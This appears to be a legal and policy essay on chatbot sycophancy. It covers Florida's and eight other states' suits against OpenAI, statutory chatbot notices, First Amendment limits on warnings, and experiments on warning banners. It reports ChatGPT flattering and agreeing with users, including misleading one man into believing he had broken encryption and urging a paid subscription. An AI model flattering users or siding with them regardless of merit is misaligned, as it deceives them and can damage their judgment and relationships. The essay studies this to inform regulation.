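The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive practices, explained the limits of this idea in *International Harvester* (1984). International Harvester's tractors could spray hot fuel when a driver loosened the fuel cap, and the company knew this for years before it properly warned owners. The FTC reasoned that half-truths are deceptive but that pure silence usually isn't, because every seller leaves something out. It still found the company's silence illegal as an "unfair" practice, because the injuries were severe, owners couldn't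 reasonably have avoided them, and a warning would have cost little by comparison.

By this reasoning, a developer tells a half-truth if it advertises its chatbot as a source of sound personal advice but knows that the chatbot tends to take the user's side. A developer that makes no such claim could still be acting unfairly if the flaw causes substantial injury.

| | Failure to warn | Deception by omission |
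|---|---|---|
| Who usually sues | An injured user or the user's family | A state attorney general or the FTC, and in many states consumers too |
| What they must prove | The developer should have warned of a danger, and the missing warning caused an injury | The omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them |
| What a court can order | Compensation for the injury | Penalties, refunds and changes to the company's conduct |

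Under Florida's consumer-protection statute, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that any particular consumer relied on a deceptive advertisement. But the statute excludes claims for personal injury or death, so parents would have to sue in tort over a child's death. Consumer-protection law can also cover financial losses that product liability mostly does not. Someone who paid for a chatbot subscription because it was advertised as offering expert advice has lost money, even if the chatbot's flattery never injured them.

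### Florida's complaint

In its complaint of June 1, 2026, against OpenAI and Sam Altman, Florida lists failure to warn among OpenAI's deceptive omissions. In a separate count, the state seeks damages for failure to warn under strict liability.

Florida's allegations about advertising describe campaigns in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and posts that promote it for managing health care. The state alleges that these advertisements "do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong, can make mistakes" or can invent information. Florida also quotes Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default."

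Florida doesn't discuss the notice in ChatGPT's window, which contains almost exactly the words that the state says the advertisements lack. It argues instead that OpenAI's take-it-or-leave-it terms of use give consumers no reasonable chance to understand how the product works, and alleges that OpenAI makes no effort to tell the public about ChatGPT's dangers. OpenAI can answer that allegation by pointing to its help pages and system cards, so Florida would do better to argue that those disclosures were inadequate.

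Florida describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI rolled out in 2025 to draw people into longer conversations. The date is wrong, since Sharma and colleagues had measured sycophancy in ChatGPT's models by 2023. But OpenAI did launch its April 2025 update because users liked it, which gives the state's claim some support. The state also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no." That ratio doesn't measure sycophancy, because the users may often have been right.

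Florida's account of Allan Brooks is more useful. ChatGPT persuaded Brooks, who had never finished high school, that he had invented a mathematical theory that broke modern encryption. A former OpenAI safety researcher examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. According to the complaint, ChatGPT also told him he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one immediately. If so, the flattery led to a sale of the kind consumer-protection law is meant to deal with. But Brooks lives in Canada, so Florida will need similar evidence about its own residents.

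*Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS, summarizes the state's claim as one of "concealing serious risks." Some of Florida's best evidence of what OpenAI knew comes from documents that OpenAI published. In 2023 the company wrote that GPT-4 might respond to unsafe requests with advice on committing crimes, and in 2025 it admitted that GPT-4o's replies had been overly supportive. It is hard to say that OpenAI concealed what it had posted on its website, though its advertisements can still mislead people who never saw the page. Other evidence has little to do with the flaw. Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world doesn't prove he knew that ChatGPT would flatter people.

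Florida says OpenAI should have disclosed dangers including self-harm, violence, addiction and cognitive decline, but it does not list sycophancy. Even if the state wins and obtains new warnings, they may therefore not cover the chatbot's tendency to side with users.

Florida is seeking civil penalties from OpenAI of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The total depends on what a court treats as one violation. Ten misleading advertisements would cost OpenAI at most $100,000 if each advertisement were one violation, but the penalty could reach $10 billion if the court instead counted each of a million misled users. The state also wants a permanent order barring OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, but it does not propose wording for a warning.

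So far, judges are known to have decided only which court should hear the case. Breckenridge (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, reported in July that Florida was trying to return it to state court. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reports that a federal judge sent it back in September. On September 28, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, the injunction would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and prevent OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. As of early December, no court is known to have ruled on the request.

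### The eight suits of October 14, 2026

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts on the same day. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They also allege that it falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable."

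The suits differ mostly in what they add to this charge. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Montana also sues under its privacy law. Arizona, the only one of the eight with a Democratic attorney general, alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. Idaho blames OpenAI for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (quoted in Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026), which will be considerably harder to prove than misleading advertising.

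Like Florida, the eight states present sycophancy as a way of manipulating users and making them dependent. That requires evidence of OpenAI's motives. A simpler case would not, because deception depends on what consumers are likely to understand. A state could argue that OpenAI invited people to ask for advice, knew that the advice was biased in their favor and didn't tell them. Each court will apply its own state's law, so the same advertisement could be illegal in Iowa and legal in Kansas.

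OpenAI responded by pointing to its protections for young people and said that "no system can be perfect," according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may date from before then. That timing would matter more for an injunction, which governs future conduct, than for penalties over past advertising. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

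The company also asked for industry-wide policies, which is reasonable for warnings. If ChatGPT were the only chatbot to disclose that it tends to take the user's side, people might switch to another that has the same tendency but no warning.

The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They may get both through a settlement. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state for $18 billion and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. A similar settlement with OpenAI could include a specific warning about sycophancy without a judge having to decide whether the law requires one.

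### Whether a notice in the app can cure an advertisement

The notice that Florida left out gives OpenAI a plausible defense. Someone who sees the farm advertisement can try the basic version of ChatGPT for free and read that it makes mistakes before relying on any answer. Kelley and colleagues found in their survey that most Americans already know generative AI makes mistakes. Altman's line about experts in your pocket may also be puffery, the legal term for exaggeration that no reasonable customer takes literally.

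Courts have often refused to excuse a misleading advertisement because the company corrected it after attracting customers. In *Resort Car Rental System v. FTC* (1975), a company rented out cars under the name "Dollar-A-Day" but charged more than a dollar a day. A federal appeals court held that a company breaks the law if it uses deception to attract customers, even if they learn the truth before they sign anything. The FTC likewise warns advertisers that accurate text elsewhere may not correct a misleading headline. Florida courts must give these federal interpretations great weight when they apply the state's statute.

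Even if a later correction can work, it has to correct the claim that was misleading. The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" corrects the impression that ChatGPT can diagnose a sick crop without error, but not the claim that it keeps teenagers safe, because a parent wouldn't read "mistakes" as a reference to self-harm. It also doesn't correct an impression of impartial advice. The notice therefore helps OpenAI most against the charge that its advertisements hide ordinary errors, and the company could largely eliminate that charge in future by adding the notice to each advertisement.

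An advertisement that invited people to bring their marriages or family quarrels to ChatGPT would need a fuller warning than those seven words. Florida's complaint quotes no such advertisement, though it does mention some in which ChatGPT creates self-care plans. A state that wanted a warning about sycophancy would have a stronger case if it found an advertisement that promised honest feedback or good advice about relationships.

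### Notices that statutes require

California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots. It defines them as AI systems that give humanlike responses and are capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, covers only systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship, partly by asking unprompted emotional questions. ChatGPT could fall under California's definition even if OpenAI didn't design it as a companion, because it remembers its users and many of them confide in it.

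California's AB 3030 applies to clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. New York Senate bill S934, as introduced in 2025, would apply to generative AI systems in general. The GUARD Act, introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to give regular notices.

The table sorts the notices into general disclaimers and specific warnings.

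| Measure | What the notice must convey | Type |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, if users might think the chatbot is a person | It is "artificially generated and not human" | General disclaimer |
| SB 243, all users | Companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" | General disclaimer |
| SB 243, known minors, every three hours | Take a break, and the chatbot is not human | General disclaimer with a precaution |
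| New York's companion law, at the start and every three hours | The user is "not communicating with a human" | General disclaimer |
| AB 3030 | AI wrote the message, and how to reach a human | General disclaimer with a precaution |
| S934 | Output "may be inaccurate" | General disclaimer |
| GUARD Act, every 30 minutes | The chatbot is not human and gives no professional advice | General disclaimer |

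None of these is a specific warning. California's notice about minors comes closest to a safety warning, but parents who read it learn only that some children shouldn't use the chatbot, not which children or why. S934 would mostly require developers to display what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already display. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human addresses a real confusion, but users don't learn from it that the chatbot tends to side with them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were also swayed just as much by replies they attributed to an AI as by replies they attributed to a person.

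Legislators have reason to prefer general notices, because these are easy to draft and an official can check compliance by looking at the screen. A statute that required a warning about sycophancy would also need a test for which chatbots are sycophantic, and somebody would have to keep the test up to date.

A person injured by a violation of California's SB 243 can recover at least $1,000 per violation. Under New York's law, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. SB 243 preserves duties under other laws, so a developer that displays the required notice can't use its compliance as proof that it owes users no further warning.

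### How far the state can dictate a warning

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. Courts apply a more lenient test, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), to some required commercial disclosures. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline him for this misleading omission because the state required only "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about his services. Such a requirement must also be reasonably related to the state's purpose, and it must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. If a required disclosure doesn't meet these conditions, the state has to satisfy a stricter test and often loses.

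*Zauderer* strongly supports a court order requiring OpenAI to correct a misleading advertisement. A statute requiring every developer to display a warning, regardless of its advertising, would be easier to challenge. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighboring states, has applied *Zauderer* to disclosures meant to protect health. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), it allowed a city to make phone shops tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow.

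In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the same court rejected a warning about glyphosate, the weed killer at issue in *Durnell*. California requires warnings on products containing chemicals it lists as causing cancer. It had listed glyphosate because an international agency classified it as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and most other regulators disagreed. California offered a milder text that reported both views. By two votes to one, the court held that even this version was controversial, because it still conveyed that glyphosate was dangerous. A literally true statement can still fail the test if scientists seriously dispute its overall message.

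Colorado had similar trouble with a 2024 law that required social media platforms to show users under 18 notices about how social media affects developing brains and young people's health. The notices would appear after an hour's use in a day, or late at night, and then repeat. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued, and in November 2025 a federal judge blocked the requirement while the case continued. He reasoned in part that the effects of social media on young people's health are still debated.

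A legislature that wanted a warning about sycophancy should therefore describe what the chatbot does and leave out disputed claims about what this does to people. The following sentence would probably survive:

> In tests, this chatbot often sided with users whom independent readers had judged to be in the wrong.

The sentence concerns the developer's own product, and anyone can check it against the test results. It reports the readers' judgment without endorsing it, which answers a developer who might object that fault in a quarrel is a matter of opinion. California's cancer warning failed even though it attributed the claim to an international agency, because the message itself was disputed. Developers can hardly dispute that models take the user's side, since they publish sycophancy scores themselves. The statute should apply only to models that have shown the tendency in a recognized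 test.

The size and frequency of a required warning also matter. In *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), the Ninth Circuit blocked a health warning that would have filled 20% of certain advertisements for sugary drinks, because the city hadn't shown that the warning needed to be that large. One line that appears when a user asks about a dispute is a light burden, but a banner across every reply might not be.

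A stronger sentence would probably fail:

> WARNING: This chatbot's flattery causes delusions and destroys relationships.

Nobody has established that chatbots cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The experiments on relationships found that flattered participants were less willing to make amends, which falls far short of showing that flattery destroys relationships. Adding that experts disagree might not save a warning that makes these claims, since California tried that with glyphosate without success. Most regulators had examined glyphosate and rejected the cancer claim, though, whereas the evidence on chatbots and delusions is thin. If better studies confirmed the link, a state could require a warning about it on much firmer legal ground.

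In the meantime, developers can mention the reported cases of delusion voluntarily, because the First Amendment limits only what the government can make them say.

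## What warnings change in users' behavior

Officials who demand warnings on chatbots expect them to change users' behavior. To be effective, a warning must be noticed, understood and believed, and the user must feel that it applies to them and act on it. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes a shorter sequence from earlier research, in which people notice, comprehend and respond. Belief and personal relevance should be separate steps because someone can understand a warning and still assume it is meant for other people.

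Users can drop out at any of the five steps toward acting on a warning. If 80% of the remaining users completed each step, only 33% would act on it (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). For sycophancy, the last two steps are probably the hardest. A user who has just been told by a chatbot that they were right in a quarrel must accept that this particular answer may be flattery, and then do something about it.

### The warning-label experiment

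Ibrahim and colleagues ran the most direct test, with 2,610 participants and analyses fixed in advance. They recruited people who had been in certain kinds of disputes, such as those about excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each participant discussed their own dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and justified.

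One group saw no label. The other three saw a banner above the chat for the whole conversation:

- The basic banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy banner identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact banner repeated the sycophancy banner and added that this has "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being."

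The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations (d). The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Basic banner | Sycophancy banner | Impact banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
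| Likelihood of using it again | No significant change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The two banners about sycophancy made participants trust the chatbot a little less, so at least some people must have noticed, understood and believed the warnings. But participants who saw these banners were about as sure they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologize or make amends, as those who saw no banner.

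These results leave room for a small benefit from the banners in three of the six comparisons. The researchers had decided in advance that the smallest effect worth caring about was d = 0.15. They would conclude that a banner had no meaningful benefit only if its confidence interval stayed below that size in the helpful direction. For willingness to repair the relationship, the basic and impact banners met this condition, but the sycophancy banner's interval reaches 0.17. For participants' belief that they were in the right, the intervals for the two banners about sycophancy reach 0.19 and 0.20, and the basic banner's effect is borderline.

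Even the largest effect in the interval, 0.20 standard deviations, would be modest. If answers on the seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which is an assumed figure, a banner with that effect would lower participants' belief that they were right by about a third of a point. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an approving chatbot left people about one point surer that they were right than a disapproving one did. The banner would undo less than a third of that difference, or about a seventh if it had the measured effect of 0.09.

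The experiment has other limits. The chatbot was instructed to take the participant's side, whereas an ordinary chatbot sometimes pushes back, and users might react differently to a warning about a bias that comes and goes. Participants had a single conversation, so the experiment can't show whether people learn from a banner over several weeks or stop noticing it. They reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologized. All four groups talked to the same sycophantic chatbot and none used a more neutral one, so the researchers couldn't measure how much of the flattery's influence a banner removed. None of the banners suggested a precaution, so the effect of adding one is unknown.

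According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) also found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. Marvel and Ju studied inoculation, which means preparing people for an influence before they encounter it.

### Why knowing about flattery may not be enough

One explanation is that flattery works on feelings rather than on the conscious judgment that a warning addresses. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2010 study by the marketing researchers Chan and Sengupta, which suggests that flattery can affect people's behavior even when they recognize it as insincere. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt just as understood and cared for with a warning banner as without one. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that participants may have accepted that chatbots flatter people, but not that this one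 was flattering them. People often believe that a bias affects others more than themselves.

PsyPost describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting facts one-sidedly. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If quarrels work the same way, a banner that warns about validation draws users' attention to what makes the reply pleasant and away from the one-sided facts that change their minds.

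Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how one-sided evidence can mislead even a perfectly rational user, one who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. If an unbiased chatbot drew its evidence from the world as it is, this user would gradually approach the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its evidence from p(d | h\*), the distribution of evidence d expected if the user's own guess, h\*, were true. If the user mistakes this for a fair sample, each example seems to confirm the guess. Averaged over many such users, beliefs come no closer to the truth, but each user becomes more confident.

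Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle in which people try to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. In an invented version, a user thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers rising by two" or "any even numbers," and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. If this sequence would come up one time in 10 under the narrower rule and one time in 1,000 under the broader one, the user's confidence in the narrower rule should rise from 50% to 99%. But if the chatbot always picks a sequence that fits the user's guess, it would offer 8-10-12 under either rule, and the user's confidence should stay at 50%.

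In the real experiment, 557 participants spent three rounds with a chatbot, and the correct rule was that all three numbers were even. Only 5.9% of those who used ordinary GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that obeyed it. Confidence rose by 5 points out of 100 with ordinary GPT-5.1 and fell by 57 with random sequences. Among participants who used a version instructed to praise them, but given no instructions about which sequences to show, 11.8% found the rule. This is some evidence that the choice of examples mattered more than the praise. The comparison with random sequences is imperfect because 16% of that group never gave a final confidence rating. The puzzle is also much less personal than a family quarrel.

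This account suggests that warnings might help, since the user in the invented example would have avoided the error by knowing how the chatbot chose its sequences. But Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated rational users in long conversations, and according to PPC Land, warning these users did not eliminate the spiraling. A likely reason is that a user who knows a chatbot sometimes flatters still can't tell which answers are flattery.

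A warning about asking a chatbot for advice on quarrels might therefore work better if it mentioned what the chatbot leaves out. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mention the other person and their perspective less often. Users can't correct for missing arguments just by trusting the chatbot less, because they still don't know what those arguments are.

### Warnings that reduced persuasion

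Warnings have worked better against chatbots that set out to persuade people. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot that tried to change their political views. Some of them first read that language models can "persuade or manipulate" and may emphasize one side of an issue. The study's main estimate is that this short warning reduced the change in participants' views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%).

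Measured in points, the reduction looks closer to a quarter than a half. The warning lowered the average change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and participants without a warning had moved by about 8. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, so neither is simply wrong, but "half" may overstate the effect. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue, but this made no detectable difference.

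Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar reduction among 1,500 British adults. A chatbot argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Participants who saw no notice moved 12.6 points toward the policy, and those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label moved 13.1. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide that it was trying to persuade them. They moved only 6.3 points.

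Of the participants who saw the plain label, 97.8% could recall it afterward, so almost all of them had noticed it. It failed because it gave them no new information. Nearly all participants without a label also knew they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of them falsely remembered seeing a label. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes probably has the same weakness, because many users already know this. The sycophancy banner did give participants some new information, but it still had little effect on their judgment of the quarrel.

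The difference most likely comes from what participants had to do to resist the chatbot. The chatbots in Orchinik and Rand's experiments mostly argued against what participants already believed, so a suspicious participant could simply keep their opinion. When a chatbot has told someone they weren't at fault in a quarrel, that person can resist only by giving up a comfortable opinion, and they get nothing from the warning to replace it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr provide some evidence against this explanation, because they found no sign that disclosure worked differently for people who already favored the policy, though their chatbot was still pushing those people further than they had chosen to go.

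The persuasion warnings also described a motive that people could be suspicious of. A developer can't copy this exactly, because nobody instructs an ordinary chatbot to flatter its users. But a developer that trained a model partly on users' approval could say so. Users might find "we trained it on answers people liked" more convincing than a bare statement that the model may agree with them. No known experiment has compared the two.

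### Warnings about mistakes, and lessons in AI literacy

Trials of warnings about ordinary errors have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian high school seniors eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested solutions, half of which were wrong. Nineteen students first read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. Seventeen read only a general introduction. The first group accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first group also rejected 37% of the correct solutions, compared with 19% in the second, a statistically significant difference.

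With only 36 students, the trial provides little evidence on whether the lesson reduced over-reliance. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect between a 27-point reduction in accepted errors and a 13-point increase. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier trials with better results. In one, a short written warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In another, reminders to verify an AI's answers reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice.

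Warnings can do harm if they lead people to reject good advice. TRR 318, a German research center, describes experiments in which participants classified images with help from an AI whose advice got steadily worse. Encouraging participants to distrust the AI did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a chatbot's advice improved people's choices on average when there was an objectively correct answer, even though the chatbot was measurably sycophantic. Making it more sycophantic reduced how much its advice brought people's choices closer together. The paper acknowledges that flattery may do more harm on topics tied to people's identity. A warning that made people distrust every answer could therefore leave many of them worse off, which is a good reason to limit sycophancy warnings to personal disputes and similar questions.

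A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which users were less likely to rely on wrong answers that included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording. This kind of warning is hard to miss because it is part of the answer. But a sycophantic model may sound most confident when it should express doubt, so the developer would need another way to decide when to add the phrase.

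Some remedies change when users see the AI's recommendation. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists delaying the recommendation and asking people to decide before they see it among the strategies researchers have tried. It also notes that explaining the recommendation alone doesn't reduce over-reliance. Deciding first could backfire when a user asks an AI about a quarrel, since someone who has written down that they were right may hold to that view more firmly. Asking them to write down the other person's complaint seems safer.

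In *AI Watchdog* (2026), neither explaining manipulative tactics to users in advance nor making them stop and think raised their reported awareness of such tactics in a conversation. Pausing could still help people who didn't notice any manipulation, since awareness is only one outcome.

Longer training looks more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested an AI literacy workshop using a school science task. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 middle school students attended the two-hour workshop and 40 did not. It covered hallucinations, bias and sycophancy, and taught habits such as asking follow-up questions. Attendees asked follow-up questions more often (59% compared with 28%) and judged more accurately whether the AI's answers were correct. Developers can't make users attend a workshop, but they can add a button for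 asking follow-up questions.

No known comparable trial has tested whether break reminders, such as California's three-hourly ones, make users less susceptible to sycophancy. Reminders have the advantage of giving users something to do. But a user can ask who was at fault in a quarrel, get an answer and send an angry message within five minutes, long before the first reminder appears.

### Browser warnings and repeated notices

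Web browsers provide some of the best evidence that the form of a warning matters. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent 60 people simulated phishing emails, which lead to fake websites that steal passwords. Of the participants whose browsers blocked the fake site with a warning and made them choose what to do next, 79% heeded the warning. Only one participant heeded a warning that appeared beside the page without blocking it. The notices under AI chat windows are much closer to this non-blocking warning.

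A clear way to avoid the risk also matters. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt and colleagues, mostly at Google, redesigned Chrome's warning about insecure connections. They made the button for going back prominent and put the option to continue behind another link. Many more users turned back, even though most still didn't understand the threat. By contrast, participants who saw the sycophancy banners apparently understood the problem but acted much as before.

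Browser warnings are an imperfect comparison for chatbot warnings. Users can usually leave a suspicious website without losing much, and a browser can check the address against a list of known dangers. Someone asking a chatbot about a quarrel may badly want the answer that the warning interrupts, and the chatbot has no similar list to check whether that person is wrong. The browser studies therefore support interrupting users and giving them an easy alternative, but they are weaker evidence of how many chatbot users would take it.

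Warnings that interrupt people also lose their effect with repetition. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time someone saw the same warning and kept falling after that, a response to repetition called habituation. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues followed phone users for three weeks and found that they obeyed warnings less over time, though the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance varied.

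A disclaimer that appears under every conversation is close to ideal for producing habituation, but direct evidence from chatbots is weak. Todkar surveyed 52 people and concluded that they may stop noticing AI disclaimers, partly because a banner at the top of AI-related texts had an average influence rating of only 3.11 out of 5. But participants gave almost the same rating, 3.12, when the text had no disclaimer to influence them, so the ratings are a poor measure of whether anyone noticed one. Some participants said that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest and therefore more trustworthy.

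Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their disclosure could also become less effective as people get used to it. A developer should therefore show a sycophancy warning rarely enough that users don't get used to it.

### Two warnings worth testing

A better warning would appear when the user asks for a verdict, refer to that conversation and offer an easy next step. Research on what triggers sycophancy can help developers decide when to show it. *Ask don't tell*, by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, varied how users phrased the same content. According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, models were more sycophantic when users sounded certain ("I am convinced...") and when they wrote in the first person. Messages about hobbies and social relationships also drew more sycophancy than messages about medicine or mental health. A developer could show the warning when a user describes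 a quarrel in the first person and then asks for approval, and omit it from most other conversations.

Dubois and colleagues also found that users can reduce sycophancy more by turning a statement into a question than by telling the model not to be sycophantic. A button could do the rewriting, so that "I was right to tell them, wasn't I?" becomes "What are the arguments for and against telling them?"

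In the first example, the user who announced a pregnancy at Christmas asks whether they did anything wrong. The chatbot shows this message before answering:

> You're asking who was at fault, and this chatbot has heard only your side. It tends to agree with the person asking and may leave out what your brother's wife would say. What would you like to do?
>
> **Hear her side first** · **Ask a neutral question** · **Continue to the answer**

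The second example doesn't interrupt. It appears inside the answer, immediately after a sentence that clears the user:

> I'm not sure about this, because I've heard only your account and I may be agreeing with you too easily. Your brother's wife might say that she had lost a pregnancy three weeks earlier and needed to hear the news privately. Would that change what you do next?

The table separates features that researchers have tested on chatbots from those that come from other fields or remain untested. None of the chatbot tests covers a whole message like these.

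| Feature | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Names the tendency to agree | Both | Tested on chatbots: it lowered trust but did not reliably change judgments of a quarrel |
| Mentions one-sided information | Both | Tested on chatbots: part of a warning that reduced political persuasion, not yet tested against flattery |
| Expresses doubt in the first person | Second | Tested on chatbots: it reduced reliance on wrong answers, depending on wording |
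| Offers a neutral question | First | Tested on chatbots: questions reduced the model's sycophancy, but whether users would press the button is untested |
| Interrupts before the answer | First | Borrowed from browser warnings |
| Makes the safer choice prominent | First | Borrowed from browser warnings |
| Refers to the user's own dispute | Both | Borrowed from health research, in which people act on risks they feel personally |
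| Appears only when the user seeks a verdict | Both | Untested, though research on what triggers sycophancy suggests when to show it |
| Presents the other person's case | Both | Untested as part of a warning |

The first example works only if users choose to hear something unwelcome. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people who could choose between chatbots preferred the sycophantic one. Many users would probably press "Continue to the answer," and more would each week as they got used to the message. The second example avoids this problem because the user reads the other person's case without asking for it. But it changes the chatbot's answer, so it is partly a product redesign.

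Both examples rely on the chatbot to present the other side fairly. A model that favors the user may write a weak version of the opposing case, which could leave the user even more confident. It also has only the user's account of the other person and may invent motives for them. The developer should have independent readers check these replies before users see them. The developer should also switch the feature off in conversations that mention abuse, because someone who is being threatened doesn't need a chatbot to argue the other person's side.

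A good trial would compare four groups: one with an ordinary chatbot, one with a less sycophantic chatbot, and one for each of the two example warnings. Researchers could use the less sycophantic chatbot to measure how much of the flattery's effect each warning removed. They should include some participants whom independent readers judged to be in the right, to check that the warnings don't lead people to abandon sound decisions. A week later, they should ask participants whether they had apologized, and ask the other person too if both agreed. The trial would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.10. That is more than twice as many as Ibrahim and colleagues recruited, but a developer with millions of users could find that many volunteers quickly.

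## If warnings change little: causation, redesign and the right to know

A user who sues over a missing warning must prove causation, meaning that the warning would have prevented the injury. Someone who would have followed the chatbot's advice anyway can't win on this claim, even if the developer clearly should have warned them. Sycophancy banners have barely changed people's judgment in experiments, so causation may be the weakest part of a failure-to-warn claim against a chatbot developer.

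### The heeding presumption

Plaintiffs often can't prove causation by testifying that they would have followed a warning. Many courts exclude such testimony as self-serving and speculative, according to Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *The Role Of The Heeding Presumption In Failure To Warn Litigation*. Some states therefore use a heeding presumption. Once a plaintiff shows that the product lacked an adequate warning, the jury assumes that the plaintiff would have followed one. The company can rebut this presumption. In New Jersey, it must produce evidence that the plaintiff would have ignored a warning, as a California appeals court explained in a 2014 opinion excerpted by Alexi, a legal research company.

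JD Supra's *50 state heeding presumption survey* lists 16 states that accept the presumption, plus the District of Columbia. They include Massachusetts, New Jersey and Ohio, while Pennsylvania and Texas accept it only in some kinds of cases. The newest decision in the survey dates from 2018, so the count may have changed. Florida and California are among the states that don't accept it. Nevada's highest court rejected it in 2009, partly to avoid encouraging reliance on warnings.

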